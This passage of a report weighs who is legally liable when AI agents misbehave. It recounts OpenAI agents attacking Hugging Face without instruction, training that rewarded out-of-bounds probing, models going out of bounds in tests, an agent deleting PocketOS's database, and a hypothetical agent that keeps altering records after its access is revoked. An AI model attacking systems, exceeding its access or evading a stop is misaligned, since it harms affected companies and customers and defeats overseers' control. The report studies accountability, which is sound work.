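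Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, had similarly argued in a July open letter that the incident arose from OpenAI's own decisions. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has said he avoids "anthropomorphizing" AI tools, because nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. That comparison doesn't fit this incident, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

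The essay's chronology wrongly places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June. They belong to the second message board, which agents started in July, so the staff who let the run continue in June could not have seen that traffic. Anyone judging their decision has to work from what was visible that day.

The requests are also less alarming than the public language. Alabama's announcement refers to "rogue AI", but its subpoena mostly concerns staff, safeguards, warnings and other incidents. Only four of the 57 items are mainly about the agents' aims or their attempts to escape oversight.

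OpenAI and some safety researchers think the model's behaviour needs explaining too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran under reduced safeguards, but also describes their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. This account benefits OpenAI because it presents the problem as one the whole industry shares.

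Researchers without that interest have reached similar conclusions. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research group IAPS, attributes the risk to advanced capabilities combined with gaps in alignment and control, and predicts more significant incidents. It recommends more oversight of models that companies use only internally, which no federal rule requires them to report. Experts interviewed for Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) cited gaps in security, monitoring and alignment together.

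Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, faults OpenAI in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, so staff should reconsider the agent's tools and whether it should continue after each change.

The AI Security Institute's tests offer some evidence that the choice of model matters. Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than the other six models. All seven had the same internet access, so access can't explain the difference. But a more capable model may simply get further, so the results don't prove that Mythos 5 was more inclined to break rules.

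Nguyen and colleagues seem right to start with people, who made the decisions and can be questioned about them. But investigators often can't judge a decision without knowing how the model behaved. OpenAI's restart on 7 July, for example, was defensible if the server's flaw was the whole problem, but much less so if training had sometimes rewarded a model for out-of-bounds probing, as OpenAI later found. Whether staff could have discovered this before the restart is a question about management, but investigators need the training records to answer it.

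The two lines of inquiry need largely different records:

| To judge management's decisions | To explain the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Approvals, refusals and risk assessments | The task prompt and scoring rules |
| Warnings from staff, and the replies | Reasoning traces from complete runs |
| Alert tickets, rotas and reasons for continuing | Training records, including what earned a reward |
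| Network settings and test results in force that day | The exact model version, kept so that somebody can run it again |
| Incident reviews and restart decisions | Repeat runs with other models, and with the suspected hazard removed |

Both also need time-stamped logs of what the agent did. A deployer like the retailer would hold most of the items in the left-hand column, while its model supplier would hold the training records and perhaps the only usable copy of the model. An investigation of the retailer would therefore probably start with the retailer's own decisions, whichever side of this argument the investigator took.

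Casar's group asked in August for the task prompt and scoring incentives. According to his follow-up, OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood report both describe them, but neither includes the originals.

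## How missing plans and untested controls are treated in law

If an organisation never ran a containment test, the consequences depend on which law investigators are applying. The missing test can be a breach even if nothing went wrong, but under some laws it may make no difference if the test would not have prevented the damage. By early December 2026, the inquiries into OpenAI had not produced a ruling on liability, so the best guides are closed cases about trading software, a bank's change of computer system and a cyberattack.

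### How an absence can count

| Legal route | What a regulator or claimant has to show | Must the absence have caused harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a specific rule | The rule applies to the organisation, which lacks the record, plan or test it requires | No |
| Negligence | The organisation owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and caused damage that the law compensates | Yes |
| Unfair practice, under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh | The practice must cause the injury or be likely to |
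| Deceptive practice, under Section 5 | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | No |
| Higher penalty | A breach of some other duty, with facts that make it more serious | No, but harm usually raises the amount |
| Adverse inference | The organisation lost evidence that it had a duty to keep | No, but the evidence must be relevant to the case |

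A regulator can prove a breach most easily when a rule sets a specific testing requirement. A European bank that skips the annual test of its response plan has broken DORA, whether or not anything goes wrong that year. The hypothetical retailer is subject to the GDPR's more general duty, which sets no fixed testing interval, so a regulator would have to show that its testing was inadequate for the risk.

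Negligence is harder to prove because the claimant must show that the failure caused the loss. Suppose the retailer never tested its stop mechanism, and its agent starts overwriting 30 addresses a minute. Staff revoke the agent's token after 15 minutes, but it keeps working for another hour, so the agent changes 2,250 records instead of 450. Customers whose addresses were among the first 450 can't blame the missing test and would have to rely on some other failure, such as the lack of a daily cap. Those affected later have a better claim, but they still have to show that a competent test would have exposed the fault and that the retailer would then have fixed it. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

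A claimant would find it even harder to link a missing document to the damage. A permission record would not have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so the claimant would have to argue that preparing one would have led someone to find the stray token.

Section 5 covers both what a company does and what it tells the public. National Law Review suggests that the FTC's current inquiry could test whether a developer acts unfairly by failing to contain an agent capable of foreseeable cyber harm, and whether it deceives people by overstating its safeguards. If the retailer's website promised that staff could shut down its agent "instantly", the 58-minute token would make that promise false. The retailer could avoid the problem by promising less. Unfairness may be hard to establish for the Hugging Face intrusion because the direct victim was a company and the agents reached very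 little customer content.

A missing response plan can also increase the penalty for a different infringement. When a regulator sets a fine under the GDPR, it considers factors including whether the infringement was negligent, what the organisation did to limit the damage and how well it cooperated. An organisation without a response plan will probably take longer to limit the damage, and may be fined more as a result, even if no rule required it to have a plan.

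An adverse inference is a court's assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the records for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and can't restore or replace them. If the loss prejudices the other side, the court may order measures to cure the prejudice. But it may tell a jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. State courts can apply different rules.

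The rule covers only evidence that once existed, so it would not apply if the retailer never logged refused requests. The retailer still has good reason to keep these logs, because without them it could not prove that its database had refused a deletion.

### Knight Capital and the lack of a stopping procedure

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. This is the closed case most like a control incident, because the system did something nobody had asked for, using its ordinary access and without being attacked.

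*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a faulty software installation at Knight. The firm's order router, which ran on eight servers, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. A technician installing new code missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

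That function had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The new code reused the flag that had once switched the function on. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, they triggered the old function, which kept sending smaller orders to the market without checking how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

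Several ordinary controls were missing:

- No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required it.
- The router had no adequate check comparing the orders it sent with the orders it had received.
- The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect it from the market.

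Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

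The SEC relied on its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to establish, document and maintain controls on their access to the market and to review them regularly. The SEC dated Knight's violation from 14 July 2011, over a year before the loss, so the breach did not depend on the damage. It also found that Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete, and that its chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule when he should have certified that the controls themselves complied.

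The SEC also criticised Knight for learning too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 the firm had run a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and one of its trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. (Anyone running a live drill should note that this loss began with a test.)

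The order says that a written procedure for a simple double-check "could have" averted the events. That was enough for a regulator enforcing a rule about controls, but a negligence claimant would normally have to prove causation by showing that the check probably would have prevented the loss.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight did not admit or deny the findings, but it had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its incident response.

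The Knight case applies most directly to stopping an agent. The retailer's daily cap and its check of the sender against the customer's record serve the purposes that Knight's unconnected limit and missing order comparison should have served. The point about reviewing code applies less well because, although a technician can confirm that eight servers hold the same program, no code review will reveal everything an agent's model might do. The SEC also had a rule written for market access, which would probably cover a broker's trading agent but has no equivalent for a retailer.

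### TSB and tests that were too narrow

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had tested its new computer platform extensively before moving to it in April 2018. On the first Monday, only about one in ten attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and callers who got through to the phone system waited around 90 minutes. TSB did not return to normal until December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

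The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, describes failures in TSB's testing. Around the end of February 2018, TSB reduced the scope of its testing of how its digital channels would perform under heavy use across its data centres. It bypassed the committee that should have made this decision. TSB had considered the risk that the test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of leaving it out. The FCA concluded that the test would probably have found a configuration fault that later prevented customers from using online banking.

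TSB's board also did not clearly know what the tests had established. The bank had made its IT department, instead of its business departments, responsible for confirming which technical requirements had been tested, apparently without explicitly telling the board about the change. SABIS, the sister company that built and ran the platform, provided a letter about its readiness, and four critical suppliers provided confirmations. These were partly statements of intention, and all but one listed unfinished tasks or tests. TSB did not ask SABIS for an updated confirmation before the move.

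The response plans had similar weaknesses. TSB's incident playbooks covered only the first 48 hours. Its rehearsals of the most serious type of incident involved only executive committee members and assumed that staff would fix everything within days, but many of the real problems took weeks. Internal reviews had found deficiencies in incident management during 2017, but TSB rated the issue as low impact and closed the actions before the migration.

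No rule specified how many days a playbook had to cover. The FCA applied two general principles, which require firms to act with due skill, care and diligence and to have adequate risk management systems. It judged the plans against the size of the change and TSB's inability to go back to its old platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, found in its *Final Notice* (2022) that TSB had breached two of its own general rules. TSB paid £48.65 million in total. According to the Bank of England, it would have paid £69.5 million without the 30% discount for settling.

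TSB's experience is most relevant to a financial firm that gives an agent a major function and then dismisses the staff who used to do it. Such a firm may be unable to return to manual work, so it needs a plan for an outage lasting weeks. The retailer's clerks can take over on the same day, so a much shorter plan may be reasonable. The criticisms of the suppliers' letters apply to both firms. A model supplier's statement that it expects its stop function to work is not a test result, and a regulated firm remains responsible for a service that someone else runs.

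The case also shows that a rehearsal can be poor evidence of preparedness. If the retailer's tabletop exercise had assumed that the supplier would answer the phone and that every address would be easy to restore, an investigator could use the retailer's record of the exercise to show how little the retailer had tested.

### Capita and the 58-hour response

Capita, a British outsourcing company, administers pensions and other services for many organisations. On 22 March 2023 someone using one of its computers downloaded a malicious file. Capita's monitoring software detected the file within ten minutes and raised a high-priority alert. The attacker took just over four hours to obtain an administrator's account, and had spread to other systems by the time staff isolated the computer, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert. The attacker went on to steal data about 6,656,037 people.

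Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated, the company argued that this was only an internal target, which it had no legal or contractual duty to meet, and that the regulator had exceeded its remit by commenting on it. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) rejects this argument. Article 32 of the UK GDPR requires appropriate organisational measures, so the regulator could consider both Capita's own procedures and common industry practice.

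It also checked whether the target was unrealistic. Across 16 other security services, target response times for comparable alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. A company therefore can't protect itself by having no target, because a regulator can judge it against its competitors' targets.

Capita also said that its security team had faced far more alerts than usual. High-priority alerts had doubled in March, but the team had responded on time to fewer than 30% of them each month since November, and it had done worse in January, when there were fewer high-priority alerts. Often one analyst covered the whole operation. Capita had also not fixed a separate weakness in how it protected administrator accounts, although it had been flagged at least three times, according to the ICO's *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

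Capita said in 2025 that its software had automatically stopped the malicious process as soon as it was detected. It had not mentioned this in its answers the year before, and its incident log did not make it clear. The regulator decided that this made no difference, because the process had run long enough to install other malware and a person still had to isolate the computer. In a closer case, Capita could have lost its defence because the log was unclear.

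The ICO found, on the balance of probabilities, that a response within one hour, or at most four, would have contained the attacker and prevented the theft. This unusually specific finding on causation is based on the timeline of how long the attacker took to obtain an administrator's account.

An investigator could apply the same reasoning to an agent, but with much shorter times. The retailer's agent could make more wrong changes in four minutes than the clerks could correct before the morning's parcels leave, so the one-hour target that the regulator thought reasonable for Capita would not protect the retailer's customers. An organisation should set its target according to how fast its own agent can do damage.

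The regulator had proposed fines of £45 million but settled for £14 million in October 2025, after Capita made written representations, admitted the infringements and agreed not to appeal. Capita had more than doubled its number of analysts after the attack, which the regulator took as evidence that the company could have afforded them earlier. US federal courts generally do not let a claimant use later improvements to prove negligence, but a company under investigation elsewhere may not have the same protection.

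Capita's case is the most relevant of the three to the retailer, because Article 32 applies to ordinary companies that handle personal data. The article covers accidental loss as well as attacks.

In the retailer's November exercise, the duty manager took nine minutes to order a stop, against a target of two. The retailer recorded the failure, changed the plan and met the target in a drill 11 days later. Capita's team, by contrast, missed its target for months. By September 2022 its managers had identified the improvements the team needed, but they did not approve the funding until January 2023, two months before the attack.

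### SolarWinds and the limits of these claims

Knight, TSB and Capita all settled, so no court reviewed the regulators' reasoning in those cases. The software company SolarWinds contested the SEC's case, and a court rejected most of it.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing the company of covering up security problems before a major cyberattack. The SEC also argued that weak cybersecurity could break a law that requires listed companies to have "internal accounting controls", including controls that allow access to assets only with management's authorisation, because a company's computer systems are assets.

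In July 2024 a federal court in Manhattan rejected the SEC's internal accounting controls claim against SolarWinds, holding that the SEC had read the law too broadly, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024). The court also dismissed most of the other claims, but let the SEC continue with fraud claims about a statement on SolarWinds' website about its security practices.

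No court decided whether that statement was fraudulent. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle, and in November they jointly asked it to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). The dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC says that its decision was discretionary and doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

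Shortly before the 2024 ruling, the printing and marketing company R.R. Donnelley paid $2.125 million to settle similar charges over its response to a ransomware attack, without admitting or denying them. The court rejected the same legal theory when SolarWinds contested it, so a settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires.

Knight, TSB and Capita might still have lost in court, because their regulators had rules that directly concerned controls, risk management or security, while the SEC tried to apply an accounting law to cybersecurity. A state attorney general who sues over an agent under a consumer protection law could face a similar objection, and would have to explain how poor containment deceived or harmed consumers. Such a law more easily covers a false public statement about testing, so companies should check their claims about AI safety against their test records before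 publishing them.

### Whether the federal practices will become the standard

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are voluntary, but lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green write in the National Law Review that the practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. They also expect the agencies' definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits.

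However, the document states that it is not legal or compliance guidance, and its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate agents. A retailer could argue that the agencies were not writing for companies like itself.

Despite the disclaimer, a court could still consider the guidance as evidence of reasonable care, because the agencies can't decide what evidence a court may consider. Capita's case is the best support for the prediction. The ICO judged the company partly against NIST's guide to incident response, a CISA advisory for operators of critical infrastructure and several industry standards. It acknowledged that none of the guidance gave a precise response time, but still used it to show that organisations should respond to serious alerts quickly. If a British regulator can use voluntary American guidance this way, an American court probably could too.

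However, the guidance in Capita's case was well established and several sources agreed on it, whereas the October practices are seven weeks old and few companies have had time to adopt them. That lack of adoption matters less because the Second Circuit, an American federal appeals court, held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that industry custom is not the measure of reasonable care.

In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Radio weather forecasts could have warned the crews to seek shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. There was no general custom of supplying tugs with radios, and only one company did so, according to the passage of the judgment that Whitney reproduces for an economics course. The court still held the tugs' owner responsible, saying that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".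 It reasoned that a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained and offered great protection.

Crew members had brought their own radios aboard, but the sets didn't work, and the owner neither supplied nor supervised them. An organisation that installs a stop mechanism and never checks it is in much the same position as that owner.

*The T.J. Hooper* makes it risky for a company to argue that other companies don't test their agents either. The argument is weakest for cheap and effective precautions, such as checking whether an isolated environment can reach the internet. The decision gives much less support to demands for expensive measures. A court is unlikely to expect a retailer whose agent changes 60 addresses a day to monitor the four layers listed in the federal practices.

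The decision left the court to decide what reasonable care required, so a published recommendation doesn't automatically become a legal duty. A company could follow all ten practices and still be negligent, or ignore several and not be. A claimant would also have to prove that the negligence caused the harm. In the tugs' case, the court found that the crews would have received the forecast with working radios.

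The prediction is therefore probably right for developers that train highly capable agents. For deployers, it probably holds only for practices that repeat older advice, such as limiting access, protecting logs and holding drills. A court should also judge conduct by what was reasonable when it happened. OpenAI's decisions in June and July came after the May guidance from six cyber agencies but before the October document.

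Contracts may make the practices binding before courts do. The disclaimer offers no protection to a company whose contract with a customer requires it to follow the practices, or whose insurance policy depends on its statement that it follows them. A company should check which of the ten practices it can carry out before agreeing to all of them.

### Criminal law and liability without fault

The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, which is hard to apply to an intrusion nobody ordered. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* that prosecutors would struggle to attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks prosecutors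 have statutes they could use if a company tested its agents recklessly. Evidence of earlier warnings would matter a great deal in such a case.

Others have asked whether companies should be liable for some agent incidents even if they took reasonable care. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. The traditional rule on wild animals is stricter than his comparison implies, because the owner is usually liable for injuries even if the cage was locked. Under such a rule, a developer would be liable for harm caused by an agent that escaped a well-tested sandbox.

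The National Law Review article on the FTC's inquiry draws on product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a dangerous product without proof of ordinary negligence. It argues that developers or deployers create the risk, control the safeguards and hold the evidence needed to explain a failure. The last reason is strongest when records are missing, because a victim who has to prove negligence may lose if the company never recorded why it let an agent continue. Strict liability would remove the need to prove that the decision was unreasonable.

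The article also identifies obstacles. Courts would have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, which companies are responsible, whether victims can recover for lost data and other economic harm, and what counts as a defect in a system that is supposed to act by itself. If the retailer's agent merged thousands of customer records, the defect could be in the model, the harness or the permissions on the database login, and a different organisation might be responsible for each.

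Under strict liability, the retailer could no longer avoid paying a customer by proving that it had tested the stop mechanism, but it could still use the test results to show that a supplier was at fault. Better testing would also still reduce the number of claims. The article warns that tougher standards could strengthen the largest companies, partly because smaller developers might struggle to get insurance.

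American policy could move in the opposite direction. According to the Los Angeles Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a liability exemption and that he opposed it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, as adopted in 2024, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not for data used professionally, so neither the retailer nor PocketOS could use the directive to recover the cost of a lost business database. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A developer that kept no usable record of its agent's actions could struggle to rebut that presumption.
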